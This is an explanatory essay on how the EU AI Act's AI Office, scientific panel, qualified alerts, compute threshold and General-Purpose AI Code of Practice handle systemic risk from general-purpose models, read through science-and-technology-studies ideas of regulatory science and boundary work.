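# The EU AI Act's scientific panel and AI Office as regulatory science institutions

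## What is regulatory science, and what does the AI Act ask experts to judge?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the providers of these models, meaning the companies or bodies that develop them and place them on the EU market. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it that a model may pose a systemic risk. The Act uses this term to mean, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

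Judging such a risk requires technical evidence that can be used in a legal procedure, where a company may dispute it. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge, use the term "regulatory science" for knowledge produced under these conditions. They developed the idea largely from American disputes over chemicals, drugs and air pollution.

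### The AI Office and the bodies around it

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. A Commission decision of 24 January 2024 created it, and it sits inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Commission holds any power the Act gives the Office.

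In EU food law, a separate agency, the European Food Safety Authority, assesses risks, and the Commission and the member states decide what to do about them. The AI Office does both jobs. Article 64, in the SpringLex edition of the Act (2024), obliges the Commission to develop the Union's expertise in AI through the AI Office. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and fine providers.

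In the same summer, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI widened the AI Office's remit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the Office exclusive competence over many AI systems as well as models. (A model is the trained network; a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot.) This covers systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for several fields, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, so the panel is not its only source of independent advice.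 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the definition of systemic risk.

Three advisory bodies work alongside the AI Office. The AI Board represents the member states. The Advisory Forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel for their expertise and their independence from providers, not to represent any group. Only the panel can adopt a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a model. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert.

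### Regulatory science

Sheila Jasanoff drew the contrast between research science and regulatory science in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. Fujigaki and Leydesdorff (2000), in *Quality Control and Validation Boundaries in a Triple Helix of University-Industry-Government*, condense it into differences of product, standards, review and time. With Jasanoff's own remarks on legal proof added, it looks like this:

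| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Papers with new and significant findings | Studies of policy problems and assessments of existing literature, often unpublished |
| Deadlines | None | Fixed by law or policy |
| Standards of proof | Methods and statistical tests that the field accepts | Official protocols and guidelines; legal tests such as "substantial evidence" |
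| Reviewers | Peers in the field | Advisory committees, interested parties and, in the end, courts |

The deadline matters most here, because a regulator who waits for better evidence, as a researcher can, has in effect decided to leave the product on the market. Waiting is especially awkward with AI models, since a provider may well replace a model before anyone has published much about it.

Someone also has to decide which parts of a regulatory question belong to scientists. Thomas Gieryn named this activity "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). His best example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for the standing of science against both the clergy and engineers. Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. Both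 descriptions were partly true, and he chose whichever excluded the rival. In advisory committees, too, a line between "the science" and "the policy" determines who gets to answer a question, and people draw it with that in mind. The AI Act draws such a line on paper by seating governments, interest groups and scientists in different bodies.

Science cannot answer some questions that look scientific. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called these questions trans-scientific in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). For example, a regulator might want to know whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice. If the expected increase is half a per cent, Weinberg reported, an experiment would need about eight billion mice to detect it at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The question is factual, but the experiment is too large to run. Weinberg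 put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident in the same class, because too few reactors had run for too few years to observe a rate.

Jasanoff argues that regulators can act on serviceable truth, meaning knowledge that is not certain but is sound enough to support a decision and fair to those it affects. One of her cases is the American carbon monoxide standard. In the early 1980s, reviewers advised the Environmental Protection Agency to stop relying on a set of heart studies that had been important to the standard. The agency's clean-air advisers reviewed the remaining evidence and found that it could still support limits in the same range. Their finding gave the agency a basis that scientists could accept for protecting heart patients without waiting for perfect data, though it did not prove that the exact limits were right.

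David Guston's *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999) describes boundary organisations, where such work gets done. They sit between science and politics, draw people from both, and answer to both. Guston's case was the office at the US National Institutes of Health that patents and licenses government scientists' discoveries. Politicians could see a return on public money in its figures, while scientists could see a service to research. The office stayed stable because it had to satisfy both groups.

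### What the experts must judge

In most of the Act, risk has its textbook meaning. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The definition of systemic risk, which SpringLex reproduces under *Article 52 Procedure*, has three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model before it reaches a user.

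Evaluators can measure some of this. A trial can test whether a model helps a novice through a laboratory procedure, but no benchmark score will establish whether the effect on "society as a whole" is significant. The likelihood that a model contributes to a kind of disaster that has never happened can't yet be determined scientifically, as with the reactor accident in Weinberg's example.

The technical-sounding phrase "high-impact capabilities" has a relative meaning. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition, explains them as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This ranks models against each other rather than measuring their danger, since some model always leads, however harmless or harmful the whole field may be. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models also use a relative standard, referring to large-scale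 harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

Since nobody can rank every new model by hand, the Act uses a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a chip performs. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text:

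$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens comes out at about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. Recital 111 adds in the compute for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, and may argue that its model is an exception.

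The drafters knew that this threshold was crude. Recital 111 describes compute as one of the relevant "approximations" of capability and expects the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, though as of July 2026 it was still 10^25. Better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. However, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models was rising four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold over two years. At that pace, a model that barely crosses 10^25 in 2026 is far from the most advanced, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Experts can provide evidence on both trends, but whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on whether the category exists to catch dangerous models or leading ones, and the Act's definition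 supports both readings.

The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use. They also cover the model's types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and the number of registered end-users also counts. The Annex doesn't weight these criteria, so the decision on a small model with few users that is highly capable at one dangerous task could depend on who assesses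 it.

### Does the category settle anything?

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues that lawmakers faced a technology whose dangers nobody could specify, and responded with a legal category, systemic risk, that doesn't specify them either. Carey calls the result institutionalised uncertainty, because not knowing becomes a stable part of the law. The thresholds determine which models have to comply without identifying the harm the law is meant to prevent, and they look backwards because they are based on models that already exist. A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations may be dangerous once someone connects it to critical infrastructure, and one above that threshold may be harmless. Carey draws a warning from EU fisheries law, where rules on the mesh of nets assumed that stocks recover if the small fish escape. The premise was already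 part of the law when scientists came to doubt it, on the grounds that taking the large fish leaves the smaller ones to breed.

In the fisheries case, though, the trouble came from a rule that was too definite. Carey, following the regulation scholar Julia Black, concedes that detailed rules leave regulators unable to adapt and loose ones leave companies unable to plan. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, by contrast criticizes the Act for putting unsettled concepts into fixed categories, and would prefer provisional ones under regular review. The two critics seem to be looking at different parts of the same provision, which has a rigid number and a loose definition around it.

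The argument for defining systemic risk loosely is that lawmakers could not have known every risk to list. They finished the text before AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that much of the Act assumes systems with stable risk profiles, which agents do not have. A closed list of systemic risks from 2023 would probably have become outdated too. Annex XIII already mentions autonomy and tools, so the Commission could designate a highly autonomous model below the compute threshold without new legislation. That seems a good reason to keep the category open, but a weaker reason to leave it empty, since an open category helps only if someone keeps specifying which risks belong in it.

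Carey's second charge is that providers will fill it in. They run the evaluations, assess the risks and choose the mitigations, and they helped draft the Code of Practice, the voluntary code that spells out the duties in detail. Carey expects the risks that engineers can quantify to crowd out the others, especially risks to fundamental rights. Regulators have also long judged pesticides and drugs on studies produced by their makers, but those regulators have an agreed protocol for checking the company's work, which the AI Office mostly lacks. The charge applies most to decisions about what the risks are and how much mitigation is enough, where providers have the most discretion. It applies less to whether a model belongs in the category, because the Commission makes the final decision and a provider that wants its model excluded has to make the case.

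The remaining objection is that the duties on systemic risk attach to models, while harm reaches people through systems. A system built on a model with systemic risk may face little more than transparency duties unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk uses. Carey sees a gap here, but also recognizes that heavier duties downstream would fall on small firms. A year later, the Digital Omnibus changed the supervision of some systems, and the AI Office can now examine both a provider's model and the chatbot that the same provider builds on it. But the Omnibus did not create a duty to assess systemic risk at the level of the system, and national authorities generally still supervise products that unrelated companies build on the model.

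## What can the scientific panel do, and what happens after a qualified alert?

The scientific panel can advise and warn, but it has no direct power over AI companies. *Article 68*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, lists its tasks, most of which concern general-purpose AI. The panel warns the AI Office of possible systemic risks, helps develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, contributes to tools and templates, and advises on how to classify models, including which ones pose systemic risk. It also supports market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI products, including in their cross-border work. Finally, it assists the Office in the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission reviews one country's disputed measure against an AI system.

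The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which established the panel, requires national authorities to apply through the AI Office for the experts' help. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.

### The two grounds for an alert

Under *Article 90* (European Commission edition), the panel may adopt an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk category.

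Suppose panel members find a model giving users working instructions for attacks on hospital networks across Europe. They could adopt an alert about a concrete risk, whatever the model's size. If they instead estimate that a company has trained a model past the compute threshold without notifying the Commission, they could adopt an alert about the model's classification without identifying a particular harm.

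The panel may find it hard to write an alert about a concrete risk when the catastrophe has no precedent, since the Act doesn't define "concrete" or "identifiable". But the panel needs only reason to suspect a risk. It probably has that if it can describe how a model would cause harm and show that the model has the necessary capabilities, even if it can't estimate the probability.

### From suspicion to decision

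Panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert, without the Commission's permission. If at least three members request a hearing, the Chair may have the secretariat organise one with outside parties to gather evidence. But the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a company could learn of the panel's suspicions before any vote.

The panel needs a simple majority of its members to adopt the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure could change this, because they have to cover voting by silence, in which members who don't object count as agreeing.

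The alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where the panel can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it must close the alert.

The Office can extend this period by asking for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The rules set no limit on the number of questions. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks a question on 12 March, and the panel replies on 2 April. Read literally, the rules move the deadline from 15 March to 16 April.

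The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur (the panel member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure.

If the Office closes the alert, the panel may not learn why. The European Commission's regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert. This omission is hard to justify, since an alert is the most serious thing the panel can produce. Recital 163, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals only help to interpret a law, and under Article 90 itself the Commission "may" use its powers.

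### What the AI Office can do with an alert

The mildest measure is a request for information. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

The Office can also test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows it to request access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It also allows the Commission to make the provider switch off logging that would show what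 the evaluators did. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate call for applicants. Evaluators must be independent of AI providers, and a provider may object if it thinks an evaluator isn't. But these rules don't prevent a member who voted for an alert from testing the model it concerns. That member would know the case well, though the provider could reasonably complain that the evaluator had already taken a side.

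Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

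In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, but only if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. It therefore can't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have complied.

Designation is the natural response to an alert about classification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission has the power to designate the model under Article 52 as one with systemic risk. Once a model is designated, its provider must assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

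The panel's regulation requires the Office to close an alert unless it launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93, which don't include designating a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can still designate the model because the Act takes precedence over an implementing regulation, but the Office might have to send an information request just to keep the alert open. Article 92 creates a similar problem by allowing evaluations to investigate systemic risk only for models already in the systemic-risk category. If an alert concerns a concrete risk from any other model, the Office would probably have to get the model designated first or present the evaluation as a compliance check.

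### How the panel gets company information

The panel will often need documents that only the provider has. It can ask the Commission to demand them, but can't do so itself. The rapporteur for a panel task makes the request, with the authorisation of at least one third of the members (20 of 60). In it, the rapporteur has to show that the task can't be done without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

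| | Qualified alert | Request for company information |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Panel members | The rapporteur for a task |
| Votes needed | 31 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| What the panel must show | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that the model meets Article 51 | That the task is impossible without the information and the request is no broader than necessary |
| Time limit for the Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
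| If the Office declines | It closes the alert, with no duty to give reasons | It must give reasons |
| What the AI Board learns | Measures, before they begin | Requests and decisions, in regular reports |

The panel needs fewer votes to request information than to issue an alert, but the Commission has more chances to refuse. Even if the Office finds a request necessary and proportionate, neither body has to act: the Office "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which "may" then issue the request. Once the documents arrive, the Office can still withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

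Only a rapporteur can request information, and the panel doesn't appoint its own rapporteurs. Members who start work on an alert on their own initiative would therefore have to persuade the Commission to appoint one, or rely on published research and their own tests of the model.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the company hands over. That normally means three people, so at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert would come from members who had not read the documents. Limiting access is reasonable because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and competitors. But most of those voting for an alert would have to rely on a summary from their colleagues that they could not check against the documents.

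### Who controls the panel's work?

Article 68 forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone, so the AI Office can't tell them what to conclude. But the Commission has a lot of influence over what they work on.

The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and proposes the rules of procedure, which the panel can't adopt without its agreement. The Commission selects the members for renewable two-year terms, appoints the Chair and Vice-Chair on the panel's recommendation, and appoints rapporteurs after consulting the Chair.

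Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The panel's most independent act, an alert that members start themselves, is therefore unpaid, apart from travel expenses. Academics often do unpaid committee work, so this may not deter them when a danger is obvious. It is more likely to matter when a doubtful case needs a slow investigation, which members would have to fit around paid tasks and a full-time job.

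The panel also benefits from working closely with the Office. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by November 2026 the panel had contributed questions to the Office's own information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can put questions to a company this way without a vote of one third of its members, provided the Office already wants to ask.

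### Would anyone find out about an alert?

The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. It is unclear whether this duty covers alerts. The duty applies to documents that fulfil the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and alerting the Office is the first task on that list. But the European Commission's regulation treats qualified alerts separately from opinions, with their own chapter and a secure channel, and the publication rule doesn't mention them.

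The argument for publication seems slightly stronger, but the secretariat could easily defend a refusal. It could also rely on the broad exception for strategic interests. Some secrecy is sensible because an alert might describe how to misuse a model that is still on sale, but that risk justifies removing details or delaying publication, not concealing that the panel issued a warning.

The AI Board might not find out about an alert either. The Office has to inform the Board only of measures it takes, so the member states might never hear of an alert that the Office closes without taking one. The absence of a public alert is therefore weak evidence that the panel has not adopted one.

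When the Commission moves towards fining a provider, the provider can see the Commission's file, but not the panel's internal documents. It does receive the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A provider could probably challenge an alert that the Commission had cited against it, but not one that had only prompted the investigation.

### A possible alert on ESM3

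ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model predicts the rest. The models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and the smallest is free to download.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four steps easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They relied on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and acknowledged that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to the danger. However, the panel needs only a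 reason to suspect systemic risk to issue a qualified alert.

Both grounds for an alert apply only to general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether ESM3 is one. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 generates new proteins, predicts their structures and labels their functions. A biologist may well call those distinct tasks, while a lawyer who has chatbots in mind may see one narrow specialty. The disagreement is about what the category is for, so more data about ESM3 would not resolve it.

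The Commission's 2025 guidelines favour the narrow reading. They suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces no human language. But the guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and the Act's own criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, but that leaves open whether the Commission could classify it.

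The compute figures may make the case harder still. Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the guideline. But they also report 771 billion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of 1.4 billion parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. Their figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version better. If it belongs to that version, then the smallest version, which anyone can download and which concerns them most, fails the compute test as well as the language test. The panel could check this, since the European Commission lists compute measurement as one of its members' areas of expertise.

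If 31 members adopted an alert about ESM3's classification, the Commission could accept the broader reading of "general-purpose" and designate the model, even though it is below the 10^25 threshold. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, preferably alongside revised guidelines. The Office could also close the alert within two weeks without explanation. The panel might do better to begin with an ordinary opinion on how to classify biological models, because the duty to publish clearly covers opinions and the Office would have to disagree in public. Neither an alert nor an opinion would retrieve the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

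### How food safety law divides the work

EU food law separates scientists from decision-makers much more sharply than the AI Act does, leaving risk assessment to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Lawmakers set up EFSA in the general food law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, after the mad cow disease crisis damaged trust in official advice. The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states can all ask EFSA for an opinion, and EFSA can also start one itself. It must publish its opinions, including minority views. When it identifies an emerging risk, it sends its evaluation to the Parliament and the member states as well as the Commission.

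The EU's ban on titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, is an example of the procedure. In May 2021 EFSA's experts concluded that they could not rule out damage to DNA and that the additive could no longer be considered safe. In January 2022 the Commission, with the member states' support, banned it from food. The scientific opinion was public, so anyone could compare it with the decision.

The boundary between science and policy was less clear than the law suggests, because calling an additive unsafe when the evidence is uncertain involves a judgement about how much doubt is acceptable. Placing that judgement in a scientific opinion is a form of boundary work that gives EFSA authority over the meaning of "safe" and lets the Commission present a ban as a response to science.

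Under the AI Act, the panel may say that it suspects a risk, but the Commission, through the AI Office, decides both whether the evidence confirms the suspicion and what to do about it. This can be faster than passing a file between institutions, and it avoids the pretence that scientists can set an acceptable level of risk without making a value judgement. However, when the Office closes an alert, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was weak or acting on it was politically inconvenient. The Commission could fix much of this without a new agency by publishing each alert and the reasons for its decision, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

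## Who wrote the Code of Practice, and whose judgement does it carry?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of what the AI Act leaves open about systemic risks and how to mitigate them. Thirteen outside experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Most large Western developers have signed it. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model, while the longer chapter on safety and security concerns only the few whose models fall into the systemic-risk category.

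### What signing does

Providers don't have to sign the Code. The Act lets them rely on it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that don't sign may get more requests for information.

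Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, confirms this, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025) credits signatories with the same presumption. The Code was meant to serve until a standard existed, but the briefing adds that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

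The Commission could also use an implementing act to give the Code "general validity", a term the AI Act doesn't define. Kutterer and Karathanasis explain that this might only confirm that the Code is valid throughout the Union, or it might impose the Code on every provider, much as German labour law can extend a collective agreement to a whole industry. In September 2026 the Commission still described the Code as voluntary.

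### From the call to the final text

Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed codes of practice for these models. The idea entered the Act during the closed negotiations of late 2023, apparently from a paper in which Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If the Code was not ready and adequate by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself.

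On 30 July 2024, the AI Office called for participants and opened a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions according to the chairs' account in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they then divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance inside the companies.

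The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and a second on 19 December. In the five weeks between, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they met the working groups, heard from providers in separate workshops, presented their work to the AI Board and the European Parliament, and received 354 written submissions. After the comment period, the chairs had about three weeks to turn those submissions into a new text.

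The third draft, due in mid-February, came out on 11 March 2025. The final version followed on 10 July, more than two months late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments that the Code was adequate.

Even this last step depended on how the Act was interpreted. The Act ties the benefits of signing to an "approved" code, but it describes both an adequacy assessment and an implementing act without making clear which counts as approval. The Commission's questions and answers pointed to the implementing act. In its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, the Commission opted for the adequacy assessment, which is quicker because it needs no vote in a committee of member states.

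### Who held the pen

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied, and did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those in charge of copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. Some later joined the scientific panel.

The chairs had more freedom than the committees that write European standards, which must seek consensus. They could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. Nobody formally voted on the text.

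Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work, has since published a detailed account of the process. He knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument that officials had independent experts draft in this way. He finds that responsibility for the result is diffuse. The chairs wrote the text, the providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. In practice, these steps were not independent, because by July the text already reflected what each side would refuse to accept. Peukert argues that the signatures and the approval could not otherwise have followed within three weeks.

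Outsiders can't easily check this, because every chair signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The declaration also binds Peukert, who is assessing a process he helped to run. Some confidentiality makes sense when experts have to speak frankly about large companies. But the Code is due for review at least every two years, so the first two reviews could be over before the chairs are free to explain why they wrote what they did.

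The AI Office hosted the meetings, designed the process, wrote the consultation questions and gave the chairs legal advice. The European Commission calls the Office's role "pivotal". Although the Act names the public summary of training data as something a code should cover, the AI Office wrote the template for that summary in-house and gave participants one chance to comment. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

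The Commission presented the drafts as the work of independent experts, but when it invited companies to sign, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports. Both descriptions are partly true, like Tyndall's two accounts of science, and each suits its audience. The public has more reason to trust a text by independent experts, and companies have more reason to sign one they helped to shape.

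### The list of systemic risks

The chairs' most consequential choice was probably which risks every signatory must assess. The list changed its place in the document and its contents over the four versions:

| Version | Form | Where the risks appear |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One document of 36 pages | A section of their own |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One document of 66 pages | Within the section on models with systemic risk, with a note from the AI Office |
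| Third draft, March 2025 | Four documents | An appendix |
| Final text, July 2025 | Three chapters | An appendix to the safety and security chapter |

The first draft named six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

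The AI Office added its own box to the second draft, in which it noted that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the chairs' thoughts about it "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk to cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Discrimination had moved to a second list, of risks that providers should consider. The final text kept the same four compulsory risks and also requires providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole. A provider therefore always has to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it has to assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if it first decides that its model poses such a risk.

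The AI Office's note is a clear case of boundary work. In it, the Office treated the meaning of systemic risk as a question of legal interpretation, which would give the Commission the authority to answer it. By drafting a list, the chairs treated it as a question that experts could answer from research and industry practice. Neither view is complete, because whether mass discrimination belongs in the same legal category as a biological weapon depends on which harms the EU wants to subject to its heaviest duties.

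There is a legal case for moving discrimination, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. The outcome only partly fits Carey's prediction that measurable risks would crowd out fundamental rights, since nobody can yet measure loss of control.

In the end the list stayed in the Code, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal mainly with which models and companies the Act covers. Keeping the list in the Code is convenient for the Commission, which can hold signatories to the list without having written it. But no public authority had to explain in its own name why one risk was kept and another removed, and a company that hasn't signed the Code is not committed to the list.

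### Too much access for providers, or too little?

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that civil society groups accused the chairs and the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. Providers did have dedicated workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting, which other participants did not. The others could submit written comments and attend plenaries, where few people could speak, and working-group meetings, where, according to the European Commission, participants could put questions to the chairs and answer polls. Some 1,000 people took part, so few can have spoken at length.

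Defenders of the workshops rely on Article 56(3) of the Act, which lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Peukert adds that providers know the technology best and are the only ones who can sign. The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked, and the AI Office promised to share the workshop minutes with all plenary participants.

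The legal argument seems sound, since the Act does treat providers differently. The practical argument is a good reason for the chairs to hear from providers at length, but not to hear from them separately. A company that says a test is unworkable is making a technical claim, which an independent evaluator in the room might have contradicted, whereas someone reading the minutes can reply only after the meeting is over.

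Industry made the opposite complaint. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, objected that developers made up only 4 per cent of participants, or about 40 of 1,000, and that participants had only ten days to comment on the first draft. The second objection is fair, and the short deadline hurt small organisations more than large companies with legal departments. The 4 per cent figure matters much less, because the chairs did not count votes and a group's size therefore gave it no direct power. Developers also had their own meetings.

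The providers' real power was their ability to refuse to sign. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in March 2025 that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous draft, and it saw some improvements in the third. A voluntary code without the main developers would have been a failure for the Commission. But if the Code failed, the companies risked having the Commission impose common rules that might have been stricter. Civil society groups had no comparable threat to make against either side, however many of them took part.

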